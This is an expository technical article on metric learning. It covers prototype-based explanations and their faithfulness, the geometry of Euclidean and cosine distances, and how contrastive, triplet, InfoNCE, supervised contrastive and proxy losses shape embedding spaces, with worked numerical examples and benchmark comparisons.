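# Metric learning, the geometry of embedding spaces, and explanations by distance to prototypes

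## Embedding spaces, prototypes and what makes an explanation faithful

Metric learning trains a neural network to represent inputs as points whose distances reflect a given notion of similarity. The network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers that serve as the coordinates of a point. For example, two photographs of the same bird species should end up closer together than photographs of different species. Face verification, image search and recommendation systems all rely on such distances.

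The same distances can also serve as explanations. If a network places a new photograph very close to a stored photograph of a sparrow, one can show the user both pictures and say that the network chose "sparrow" because the new bird resembles the stored one. Researchers call this a prototype-based explanation. It is appealing because people often argue from cases too, as when a radiologist compares a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours. Most of the difficulties with these explanations arise because a comparison can sound right to the user without describing what the network computed.

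### Two measures of closeness

The encoder is the part of a network that maps an input to a vector, called the input's embedding. Embeddings lie in the embedding space, which many papers call the latent space, and usually have far too many dimensions to picture. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) chose between 128, 256 and 512 dimensions for ProtoPNet, the image classifier on which most later prototype networks build. Individual coordinates seldom have a meaning that could be named in advance. The important property of an embedding is its position relative to other embeddings, which is commonly measured in two ways.

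Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. For vectors a and b it is

‖a − b‖ = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …).

It is zero for identical vectors and has no upper limit. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which one gets by dividing their dot product by their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so it can give a very different picture of how close they are than Euclidean distance does. For example, the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (4, 3) point in the same direction and have a cosine similarity of 1, but the Euclidean distance between them is 4.

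The disagreement over ranking disappears once every vector has length 1. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b,

and for unit vectors the first two terms are both 1 while the dot product is the cosine itself, so

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2cos(a, b).

For vectors of unit length, the squared distance rises steadily from 0 to 4 as the cosine falls from 1 to −1. Both measures therefore rank the stored vectors in the same order, from nearest to farthest. The values still differ, so a network that uses them in further calculations can produce different outputs depending on the measure.

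*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien et al., 2026) lists the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoPool as Euclidean, and TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet as cosine-based. It also points out two problems in the cosine family. First, some of these networks fix the length of the stored vectors but not the length of the input's embedding, so doubling the embedding's length doubles every similarity. Second, the cosine distance, 1 − cos, is not a true distance because it breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For the unit vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the cosine distance from the first to the last is 1, but the distances by way of the middle vector add up to only 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The angle between vectors does obey the triangle inequality.

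### What a prototype is

A prototype is a vector in the embedding space to which inputs are compared, either to make a decision or to explain one. It usually comes from a training example, so the user can look at the original photograph, for instance, which may be meaningful to her when a list of 128 numbers is not. A prototype can represent a whole input or, if it is a part prototype, a piece of one, such as a bird's head. The network compares part prototypes with local regions of the image.

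Suppose an encoder maps photographs of birds to unit vectors in the plane, and three training photographs, two of sparrows and one of a wren, serve as prototypes. The encoder maps a new photograph to (0.8, 0.6).

| Prototype | Position | Cosine similarity to the new photograph | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow A | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Sparrow B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Wren | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

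The two right-hand columns follow the formula above and rank the prototypes in the same order. To choose a species, the network could copy the label of the nearest prototype, Sparrow B, or it could multiply each similarity by a weight and add up the results for each class. Suppose each sparrow prototype has weight 1 and the wren prototype has weight 2 because it is the only one for its class. The sparrow score is 0.80 + 0.96 = 1.76 and the wren score is 2 × 0.60 = 1.20. Both methods give "sparrow", and with either one the user might see the new photograph next to Sparrow B with the figure 0.96 beneath.

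That display amounts to saying "this input is like that example". A recent survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), paraphrases such explanations as "you were classified like these cases". They also imply that the network classified the input as it did because of the resemblance. Looking at the two birds can confirm that they are similar, but it cannot confirm this implied reason, which depends on the inner workings of that particular network.

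### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the two qualities, usually called plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Either can occur without the other. For example, a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce fluent, sensible reasons for a classifier's outputs, but nothing ensures that those reasons reflect how the classifier produced them.

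An unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when it is plausible, because an unconvincing one would at least make people cautious. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows what the prediction was actually based on.

Unfaithful explanations can still help people, so testing whether an explanation helps does not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that marks words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It marks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking marks, and their decisions improve, even though the marks have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore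 keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether, since people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

Agreement with the model's outputs does not make an explanation faithful either. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model never used race.

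Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will find a perfectly faithful explanation, because explanations lose something by simplifying. They ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This approach seems right for prototypes too, because a prototype explanation can be more faithful for one photograph than for another.

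### Why researchers call these models interpretable by design

Rudin proposes building models that provide their own explanations, which are then "faithful to what the model actually computes", instead of adding explanations afterwards. Prototype networks are an attempt to do this for images. Chen and colleagues stress that the comparisons in their network are part of the classification itself. In the bird example, the similarities 0.80, 0.96 and 0.60 are the only inputs to the final sum.

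*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of part-prototype models, divides the case for ProtoPNet into three claims: the last layer is a simple linear model that anyone can inspect, the decision rests solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful, representative parts of the data. The first two are facts about the architecture that one can verify by reading the code. The third depends on what the encoder has learned and what a person will recognise in the result, so no choice of architecture can guarantee it.

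This is why Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs proof. They would hold explanations from such models to the same tests as explanations added afterwards.

### Four questions

Before testing whether a prototype explanation is faithful, one has to decide what it asserts. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that researchers share a general idea of faithfulness which leaves important choices open, among them what the explanation is supposed to claim about the model. They work with explanations that score or select input features, but the point carries over. "This input is like that example, and that is why" bundles together at least four assertions, and each needs its own check:

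1. Is the output computed from the distances?
2. Are the prototypes shown the ones that determined it?
3. Did the highlighted part of the input produce the similarity?
4. Does a person see in the pair the property that the encoder measured?

A yes to the first does not settle the other three.

**Is the output computed from the distances?** The bird network computes its output from the distances by construction. An ordinary classifier with an added search for the nearest training photograph does not. The search may return the same Sparrow B, and the screen may look identical, but the classifier would have given the same answer without the search. Some methods pick prototypes only for how well they represent the training data. Those prototypes can summarize a dataset well without playing any part in a decision.

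**Are the prototypes shown the ones that determined the output?** Suppose a second photograph lands at (0.352, 0.936). Sparrow B is again the nearest prototype, with a similarity of 0.96, but the similarity to Sparrow A is only 0.352 and the similarity to the wren is 0.936. With the same weights as before, the sparrow score is 1.312 and the wren score is 1.872, so the network classifies the photograph as a wren. A display of only the top prototype would show Sparrow B at 0.96 for both photographs, although the outputs differ. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, give a similar example in which a royal penguin's beak is the top prototype for two images, but the network classifies only one of them as a royal penguin.

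Even here, whether the explanation counts as faithful depends on the test. If we delete Sparrow B from the sum for the first photograph, the sparrow score drops to 0.80, below the wren score of 1.20, and the output changes to "wren". If we keep only Sparrow B, the output stays "sparrow". By both tests, the explanation named a prototype that mattered. It fails only if the displayed fact must guarantee the output, which the second photograph shows it does not. Shanklin and colleagues have this kind of disagreement in mind. A user who wants to know what would have changed the decision needs a different test from one who wants a guarantee.

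**Did the highlighted part of the input produce the similarity?** An embedding such as (0.8, 0.6) does not show which pixels produced it. Networks with part prototypes compute one vector for each cell of a coarse grid over the image, so they can mark the cell that matched. The marked patch explains the match only if that cell's vector depends on that patch. If the encoder has mixed in information from elsewhere, such as the branch the bird sits on, a box around the head points to the wrong evidence, even though the arithmetic from similarity to output is just as transparent. Elhadri and colleagues count such spatial misalignment among the open problems of these models.

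A person comparing two matched images may not see the property that the encoder measured. Two photographs of a bird's breast, for example, may share a colour, a texture and an outline, and the user cannot tell from a similarity score of 0.96 which of these brought the embeddings together. She will settle on one, probably the one she would have used herself.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, analyse a similar problem in text classifiers. One component selects a few words and a second component predicts from those words alone. By the usual standard the selected words are a faithful explanation, since the predictor provably received nothing else. But the selector could already have made the decision and passed it on by choosing words near the beginning for one class and near the end for the other. The predictor would then respond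 to the words' position and ignore their meaning. A reader who takes the words as evidence would be wrong about the model, even though everything she was told was true. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the steps of a computation must also match what people will take those steps to mean. A distance to a prototype can be misread in the same way, because the decision can depend entirely on that distance while the picture shown with it suggests the wrong reason.

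In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) set a demanding condition, that two image patches should be similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a human. They argue that pointing to a resemblance only works as an explanation if similarity has the same basis for the network and the user. Otherwise the user would have to interpret the embeddings herself, which the prototypes were supposed to make unnecessary.

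The condition is probably stricter than necessary, because people can learn to follow a notion of similarity that is not their own. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposes to help them by showing several training patches for each prototype, where earlier networks showed one. If the patches differ in shape and texture but are "all the same shade of blue", the user can work out that the similarity is based on colour. She is still guessing, though, and if the blue patches are all feathers with the same texture, she can't tell whether the encoder measured colour or texture.

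## How training losses pull embeddings together and push them apart

An encoder learns which shared properties should bring two embeddings together by minimizing a loss, a formula that turns the current embeddings into one number. The number is larger the worse the embeddings fit the intended notion of similarity. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss, the direction of change that would raise it fastest, and adjusts the encoder slightly in the opposite direction. In metric learning, the result can be pictured as forces that pull some embeddings together and push others apart. Losses differ in which embeddings act on which, and how strongly.

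Every loss needs an input, called the anchor, and other examples that count as positives or negatives for it. If the data have labels, the positives are usually images with the anchor's label. Without labels, researchers make a positive by altering the anchor, for instance by cropping it or shifting its colours, and treat other images as negatives. The altered copies are called augmentations or views.

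### Pairs and a margin

Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, wanted a network that maps similar inputs to nearby points. Their pairwise contrastive loss looks at two embeddings at a time. With d for the Euclidean distance between them and m for a margin chosen in advance, and leaving out constant factors, it is

d² for a positive pair,

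max(0, m − d)² for a negative pair.

The derivative of d² is 2d, so the two embeddings in a positive pair attract each other more strongly the farther apart they are, and the pull stops only when they coincide. The embeddings in a negative pair repel each other with strength 2(m − d), which is greatest when they coincide, and they stop repelling once they are at least m apart.

Small changes to the formula can alter this behaviour. BAIR's *ContrastiveLoss*, a documentation page for the Caffe deep-learning software, records that the first implementation used m − d² for negatives instead of (m − d)². The derivative of m − d² has size 2d, so the push nearly vanishes for negatives very close to the anchor, which are the ones that most need to be pushed away.

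*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) describes a theoretical drawback of the pairwise loss: it applies the same threshold to all pairs, however much they vary in similarity. The loss sets the same minimum distance between a sparrow and a wren as between a sparrow and a pelican. It also pulls the embeddings of a sparrow in flight and a sparrow on a branch towards a single point.

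### Triplets

The triplet loss compares two distances and leaves their absolute size open. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used it to train a face-recognition system at Google. For an anchor a, a positive p, a negative n and a margin α, the loss is

L = max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + α).

It reaches zero as soon as the squared distance to the negative exceeds the squared distance to the positive by α.

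Suppose the anchor lies at (0, 0), the positive at (1, 0) and the negative at (0, 1.2), and the margin is 1. The squared distances are 1 and 1.44, so the loss is 1 − 1.44 + 1 = 0.56. The negative is already farther away than the positive, but only by 0.44. The gradient with respect to the anchor is

2(a − p) − 2(a − n) = 2(n − p) = (−2, 2.4),

and the descent step goes the opposite way, along (2, −2.4). The anchor therefore moves right, towards the positive, and down, away from the negative. With a step size of 0.1 it lands at (0.2, −0.24). Even if the other two points stay where they are, the squared distances become about 0.70 and 2.11, and the loss drops to zero. In real training the positive and the negative receive forces of their own. The computer also changes the encoder's weights and not the points directly, so the embeddings of other images shift as well.

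For the same three points, the pairwise loss with a margin of 1 does not push the negative, by contrast, because 1.2 is beyond the margin, and it keeps pulling the positive until it sits on the anchor. Schroff and colleagues chose triplets because, they argued, a loss on pairs drives all photographs of one person towards a single point, whereas the triplet loss lets them spread out as long as other people's faces stay farther away. They did not test the two losses against each other.

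### Finding useful triplets

A triplet that already meets the margin has zero loss and zero gradient, so it does not change the encoder. If the negative in the example had been at (0, 1.5), three images would have been processed for no effect. After some training, most triplets meet the margin. For 10,000 images split evenly into 100 classes, each anchor has 99 positives and 9,900 negatives, which makes about 9.8 billion triplets. *No Fuss Distance Metric Learning using Proxies* (Movshovitz-Attias, Toshev and colleagues, 2017) points out that the number of triplets can grow with the cube of the number of images, while each training batch covers only a tiny share of them.

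Researchers therefore search for informative triplets, a process called mining. Schroff and colleagues found two problems with pairing each anchor with its farthest positive and its nearest negative. Mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate the selection, and choosing the hardest negatives early in training could make the model collapse, so that the encoder maps every face to the same vector. When the negative is closer than the positive, the loss is greater than α, and when all embeddings coincide, it is exactly α. An encoder that sees only triplets of the first kind can therefore lower its loss by collapsing.

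FaceNet instead uses semi-hard negatives, which satisfy

‖a − p‖² < ‖a − n‖² < ‖a − p‖² + α.

Semi-hard negatives are farther from the anchor than the positive is but still inside the margin, like the negative in the worked example, whose value of 1.44 lies between 1 and 2. Schroff and colleagues searched for them within each batch during training. They filled each batch with about 40 faces of each sampled person and random faces of other people. They then formed all anchor–positive pairs and looked for a semi-hard negative for each. The margin was 0.2, and most batches held about 1,800 images.

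*Deep Metric Learning via Facility Location* (2016) notes that the batches had to be that large to contain enough hard negatives, which made the method difficult to run within a GPU's memory. Its implementation uses the farthest negative available when the batch contains no semi-hard negative for a pair. Even when mining works, progress slows as the supply of semi-hard negatives drops, according to a finding cited by Musgrave and colleagues.

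### InfoNCE and temperature

One way to rely less on mining is to compare the positive with many negatives at once and let the loss weight them. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced a loss of this kind under the name InfoNCE. It has the same form as the N-pairs loss of 2016, and Musgrave and colleagues treat the two as one loss. In its usual version, s⁺ is the cosine similarity between anchor and positive, each s⁻ is the similarity to a negative, and

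L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ].

The fraction is a softmax, which turns the similarities into weights that are greater than 0 and add up to 1. We can read the positive's weight as the probability that the model picks the true partner from the candidates, and the loss is small when this probability is close to 1. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still defines InfoNCE this way, with two views of one data point as the positive pair and views of other data points as negatives.

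The constant τ is the temperature. Suppose the positive has similarity 0.8 and two negatives have similarities 0.6 and 0.1. The softmax terms are exp(8), exp(6) and exp(1) at τ = 0.1, and exp(1.6), exp(1.2) and exp(0.2) at τ = 0.5.

| Example | Similarity | Weight at τ = 0.1 | Weight at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 0.880 | 0.522 |
| Near negative | 0.6 | 0.119 | 0.350 |
| Far negative | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.129 |

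Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derive that the loss pushes each negative's similarity down with strength equal to its weight divided by τ, and pulls the positive's similarity up with strength equal to the sum of these pushes. At τ = 0.1 the near negative gets a push of 1.19 and the far one a push of 0.008, so about 99% of the repulsion falls on the near negative. At τ = 0.5 the pushes are 0.70 and 0.26, and the near negative's share is 73%. The ratio between two pushes is exp((s₁ − s₂)/τ), which is about 148 at τ = 0.1 and 2.7 at τ = 0.5. A low temperature therefore acts like hard-negative mining, because it concentrates the loss on the negatives closest to the anchor.

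Wang and Liu also analyze the extremes of τ. As τ approaches zero, only the nearest negative counts, and InfoNCE becomes a triplet loss with margin zero. A model they trained with this limiting loss learned nothing useful. When τ is very large, the loss pushes every negative away equally, regardless of distance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this equal-push loss reached 74.8% accuracy, against 83.3% for InfoNCE at τ = 0.3. When they restricted it to the nearest 4,095 negatives, it reached 84.8%. The softmax's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from its focus on hard negatives.

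That focus has a cost when the positives are augmentations. The nearest negatives are then often other photographs of the same kind of thing, and a low temperature drives them away hardest. Wang and Liu measured the average cosine similarity between images of the same class in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. It was 0.10 at τ = 0.07 and 0.34 at τ = 1. Higher temperatures kept a class together but left the embeddings as a whole crowded into a smaller region. Accuracy was best in between, at 56.4% for τ = 0.3, compared with 51.8% and 48.3% at the two ends. (They measured accuracy by freezing the encoder and training a linear classifier on its embeddings.)

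Changing a single training setting more than tripled the typical similarity score between two images of the same class. A similarity of 0.3 could therefore be unremarkable for one encoder and unusually high for another, which matters to anyone who reads similarity scores as explanations.

### Several positives at once

With labels, there is no need to repel other photographs of the same class. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, extend InfoNCE to count every image in the batch with the anchor's label as a positive, along with the anchor's own augmented copy. If P is the set of positives and |P| their number, the loss for one anchor is

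L = −(1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} log [ exp(s_p/τ) / Σ_a exp(s_a/τ) ],

where the sum over a runs over all other images in the batch, positives and negatives alike. With a single augmented copy as the only positive, this is InfoNCE again.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a positive's similarity is its softmax weight minus 1/|P|, divided by τ. The loss therefore pulls a positive closer if its weight is below 1/|P| and pushes it away if its weight is above. In the example at τ = 0.1, suppose that the image with similarity 0.6 is relabelled as the same species as the anchor, while the embeddings stay the same. InfoNCE pushed this image away with strength 1.19. Under the supervised loss it is one of two positives, each with a target weight of 0.5, and since its weight is only 0.119, the loss pulls it in with strength 3.81. The other positive, whose weight is 0.880, is pushed away with strength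 3.80. The two positives end up equally close to the anchor. At its minimum, with classes of equal size and enough dimensions, the loss gathers each class at one point and places these points equally far apart.

Khosla and colleagues show that scaling embeddings to unit length also multiplies each force by √(1 − s²), which is 0.6 for a similarity s of 0.8 but only 0.14 for 0.99. Positives that already match the anchor therefore contribute little, and more distant ones dominate. The researchers conclude that explicit mining is unnecessary, although they needed large batches to get this benefit.

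*Tuned Contrastive Learning* (2023) objects that the push from a hard negative weakens as the batch and its number of positives grow, because the denominator also includes all the positives. In the example, the weight of the negative at 0.6 falls from 0.119 with one positive at 0.8 to 0.013 with ten positives at 0.8.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a network trained with the supervised loss reached 78.7% accuracy. The same set-up reached 57.4% with the N-pairs loss, which uses one positive from a different image of the same class and has no adjustable temperature. Khosla and colleagues attribute the gap to several things the N-pairs loss lacks, including the extra positives and a lower temperature. The supervised loss beat the best published result for ordinary classification training with the same network and augmentation by only about half a percentage point.

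They also derive the triplet loss as a special case with one positive, one negative and a margin of 2τ. The derivation is rather loose, because one step assumes the positive is much more similar to the anchor than the negative is, and the next works only if the two similarities are nearly equal. Wang and Liu's limit as τ approaches zero connects the two families more rigorously.

Khosla and colleagues compute the loss on 128 numbers that a small extra network produces from the encoder's 2,048-number embedding. After training, they discard the extra network and use the embedding. The loss therefore shapes distances between embeddings only indirectly, which matters for any later explanation based on those distances.

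### Proxies

The losses so far compare training examples with each other, which is why the choice of examples in a batch matters so much. Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues avoid the problem by learning one vector for each class, called a proxy, together with the encoder's weights. Each anchor then has one positive, the proxy of its own class, and the proxies of all other classes are its negatives. Their loss, Proxy-NCA, is

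L = −log [ exp(−d(x, q⁺)) / Σ exp(−d(x, q⁻)) ],

where x is the anchor's embedding, q⁺ its class's proxy and the q⁻ the other proxies. For the 10,000 images in 100 classes, a full pass takes a million comparisons between images and proxies, where there were 9.8 billion triplets. No mining is necessary, because the proxies all fit in memory and every anchor can meet all of them. In the experiments of Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, Proxy-NCA converged about three times as fast as the triplet-based methods, with batches of 32 images where the others used 128.

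The triangle inequality can justify replacing training examples with proxies. Suppose d is a true distance and every training example lies within ε of its proxy. Replacing a positive and a negative with their proxies then changes the difference between the anchor's two distances by at most 2ε. If the anchor is more than 2ε closer to the positive's proxy than to the negative's, it must also be closer to the positive than to the negative. This guarantee is only useful if the classes are compact compared with the gaps between them, and at the start of training they usually aren't.

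Proxy-NCA leaves the positive proxy out of its denominator. *Proxy Anchor Loss for Deep Metric Learning* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) writes the loss with cosine similarities and shows that, as a result, the pull towards the positive proxy always has strength 1, however far the image is from it. The pushes from the negative proxies do depend on distance, through a softmax. Images also no longer influence one another directly, so the loss can't take into account that one image is harder than the rest of its batch.

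Their own loss, Proxy-Anchor, reverses the roles. Each proxy q serves as an anchor and meets all the images in the batch:

L = (1/|Q⁺|) Σ_{q∈Q⁺} log(1 + Σ_{x∈X⁺} exp(−α(s(x, q) − δ))) + (1/|Q|) Σ_{q∈Q} log(1 + Σ_{x∈X⁻} exp(α(s(x, q) + δ))).

Here Q is the set of all proxies, and Q⁺ is the set of proxies whose class occurs in the batch. X⁺ contains the batch's images of q's class, and X⁻ contains the rest. δ is a margin, and α now sets how much more weight the loss gives to hard examples. The first part of the loss pulls images towards their class's proxy, and the second pushes images of other classes away from it. Because the images of a class share one logarithm, the pull on each depends on how far the others are from the proxy. With α = 10, an image whose similarity to its proxy is 0.5 is pulled e⁴ ≈ 55 times as strongly as one at 0.9. Proxy-Anchor makes the same number of comparisons as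 Proxy-NCA. Researchers have since applied it to the states of reinforcement-learning agents as well as to images.

A proxy usually can't serve as an explanation by example, although *ProxyNCA++* (2020) describes proxies as representing classes by prototypes. A proxy is a free vector that training positions to minimize the loss, and there may be no image whose embedding lies at that point. A user who asks what the proxy for "sparrow" looks like can only be shown a nearby image, whose distance to the input may differ from the proxy's.

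### How much the choice of loss matters

In 2020, Musgrave and colleagues re-examined the large improvements that metric learning papers had reported between 2016 and 2019, and found that many comparisons had changed other things along with the loss. One widely cited 2017 paper had used a stronger network than its competitors, and most papers had tuned their settings on the test data. The results quoted for the two oldest losses were also too low. Some seemed to come from a 2016 implementation that used only a small fraction of the pairs and triplets in each batch and set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value tends to be around 0.1.

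For their own comparison, Musgrave and colleagues trained the same pretrained network with each of 13 losses, and used one of the losses with mining as well. They used three standard datasets, CUB200 (birds), Cars196 (cars) and Stanford Online Products. They tuned each loss by cross-validation on half of the classes, tested it on the other half and averaged ten runs. Their main measure, MAP@R, is calculated from the R embeddings nearest to a query image, where R is the number of other images in the query's class. The score is higher when more of these embeddings belong to that class and when the correct ones come first. A perfect score is 100.

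| Loss | CUB200 | Cars196 | Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| No metric learning | 14.2 | 5.9 | 23.4 |
| Pairwise contrastive | 26.5 | 24.9 | 44.4 |
| Triplet | 23.7 | 23.0 | 43.4 |
| InfoNCE / N-pairs | 25.1 | 24.4 | 45.3 |
| Proxy-NCA | 24.2 | 25.4 | 47.2 |
| Best of all tested | 26.7 | 28.1 | 47.4 |

The figures are for embeddings joined from four trained networks. Metric learning helped a great deal, but the 2006 loss came within 0.2 points of the best loss on birds and within about 3 points on the other two datasets. Many papers had claimed more than twice its accuracy. The study is six years old and did not test the supervised contrastive loss or Proxy-Anchor, but its warning about untuned baselines still applies to newer comparisons.

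*Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss* (Zeng, 2025) examines the shape of the embedding space as well as accuracy. Zeng trained small networks with the pairwise contrastive loss and the triplet loss and measured how far embeddings scatter around their class mean. On artificial data with ten clusters of 200 points, this variance was 0.074 for the triplet loss and 0.031 for the contrastive loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was 0.0059 for the triplet loss and 0.0030 for the contrastive loss. The triplet loss also placed the classes farther apart on both datasets.

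Zeng attributes the difference to how the two losses distribute their updates. In the contrastive runs, 65% of the pairs still had a non-zero loss, with an average gradient size of 0.12. In the triplet runs, only 38% of the triplets did, but the gradients averaged 0.27. The table gives these figures for epoch 100, although the training ran for 50 epochs. By the paper's own formula, the contrastive loss stops separating negative pairs once they meet the margin, although Zeng writes that it continues. Only the positive pairs keep moving, and this alone would be enough to make the classes more compact.

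The finding about variance is believable because the formulas give reason to expect it, but it is unclear how large the difference is in general. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small datasets with ten classes each, and for the bird and car images Zeng trained only a final layer on top of a frozen network. Zeng also used a margin of 1 for both losses without tuning it, although the margin is a distance in the contrastive loss and a difference of squared distances in the other. On MNIST, the average separation between classes under the contrastive loss was 1.03, close to the distance at which that loss stops pushing embeddings apart, so a larger margin might well have changed the result.

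Zeng's accuracy results deserve less weight. The triplet loss gave the best accuracy on all the datasets, including the birds and cars on which Musgrave and colleagues had found the opposite. But with Zeng's triplet model, the nearest image was of the right bird species only 34% of the time, compared with about 51% for a pretrained network without any metric learning in the tests by Musgrave and colleagues. The two studies used different networks and probably different splits of the data, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that Zeng's retrieval models were much less accurate than they could have been.

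### What the pairs encode

In all of these formulas, similarity is defined only by the choice of which examples are positives and which are negatives. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* shows that when the InfoNCE loss is at its minimum, the score for an anchor and a candidate estimates how much more likely the candidate is as the anchor's partner than as a random draw from the data. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the loss, in the limit of many negatives, as measuring the mismatch between the way the researchers sampled the pairs and the distribution that the model implies. A high similarity therefore means that, as far as the encoder has learned, two inputs would be likely to occur as a positive pair.

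Wang and Liu show with a simple example that the loss can be the same whether or not similar images are neighbours. They draw four images on a sphere, each next to its augmented copy, with similar images close together. Swapping two of the images along with their copies separates the similar images but leaves the loss unchanged. If a trained encoder nevertheless tends to place similar images together, Wang and Liu credit the strong augmentations and the network's ability to abstract.

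The choice of augmentations affects which features can make two images match. Wang and Liu cropped and flipped their images, shifted the colours at random and turned some images grey. An image and its grey copy form a positive pair, so training favours an encoder whose embeddings depend little on colour. If such an encoder places two yellow birds close together, a user will probably assume at first that colour is the reason, and that will probably be wrong. Training on species labels instead favours an encoder that uses colour wherever it helps to tell species apart.

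Khosla and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the two kinds of pairs lead to different embeddings. They trained one encoder on ImageNet with labels and another with augmentations only, then trained both further on twelve other datasets. Their average scores were nearly equal, at 84.3% with labels and 84.8% without. But the encoder trained with labels did better on breeds of pets (93.5% against 89.2%) and worse on types of scenes (58.0% against 63.5%). This may be because ImageNet's labels mostly name objects and animals.

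Labels also don't specify which features should determine the grouping. Any property that separates photographs labeled "sparrow" from those of other birds will lower the loss. If most sparrows in the training set sit on a branch and most other birds don't, grouping photographs by the presence of a branch can lower the loss too.

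## The arrangement of classes in a trained embedding space

A training loss determines which embeddings attract and repel one another. For several losses, researchers have proved which arrangement of embeddings minimizes the loss, and it is very regular. When the loss uses class labels, the best arrangement depends only on those labels and not on what the images look like. Trained networks come close to these arrangements in some respects but stay far from them in others.

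### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, describe what InfoNCE favours in training without labels by two properties. Alignment means that two views of an image lie close together, and uniformity means that the embeddings as a whole spread evenly over the unit sphere. The measures for both are losses, so lower values are better:

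L_align = E ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖^α,

L_uniform = log E exp(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²).

f is the encoder, and α and t are positive constants. E is the average over positive pairs in the first formula and over independently drawn inputs x and y in the second.

L_uniform uses an exponential because an average squared distance would not detect clumping. Four embeddings on a unit circle can sit in two coinciding pairs at opposite points, or at the corners of a square. The average squared distance is 2 in both cases, counting each point's zero distance to itself. But with t = 2, L_uniform is −0.69 for the two pairs and −1.35 for the square, because the exponential gives close neighbours far more weight than distant ones. Wang and Isola prove that only a perfectly even distribution minimizes the measure.

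InfoNCE contains both properties. If we write the logarithm of its fraction as a difference, it becomes

L = −s⁺/τ + log(exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)).

The first term measures alignment and falls as the positive's similarity rises. With M negatives, the sum is roughly M times the average of exp(s⁻/τ), and for large M the positive's contribution hardly matters. The second term therefore approaches the constant log M plus the logarithm of that average, which is smallest when the embeddings spread evenly. Wang and Isola prove this limit and show that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

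No encoder can satisfy both properties perfectly on a finite dataset. Perfect alignment puts all views of a photograph at one point, so 10,000 photographs occupy at most 10,000 points and leave the rest of the sphere empty. Neither measure depends on which photographs are neighbours, so the swap in Wang and Liu's example would leave both unchanged.

### The simplex optimum

The best arrangement is more constrained when training uses labels. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) prove in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that the supervised contrastive loss is lowest only in the arrangement already mentioned, with each class at a single point and all these points equally far apart. The points are the corners of a regular simplex centred on the origin, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four.

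The proof makes four assumptions:

- Every class has the same number of images.
- All embeddings have the same length.
- The space has at least K − 1 dimensions for K classes, because K equidistant points do not fit into fewer.
- The encoder is powerful enough to place each training image anywhere.

It also leaves out the small extra network on whose output Khosla and colleagues computed their loss.

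Repulsion between classes does not by itself explain their even spacing, because the forces depend on the mix of classes in each batch. A batch of six sparrows, two wrens and a pelican has a different best arrangement from a batch with three of each. No arrangement is best for all batches, and the simplex minimizes the loss only when it is summed over every possible batch. Graf and colleagues checked this numerically for 12 points on a circle in three classes, which allow 167,960 different batches of nine. Gradient descent reached an average loss of 12.12016, against a theoretical minimum of 12.12015.

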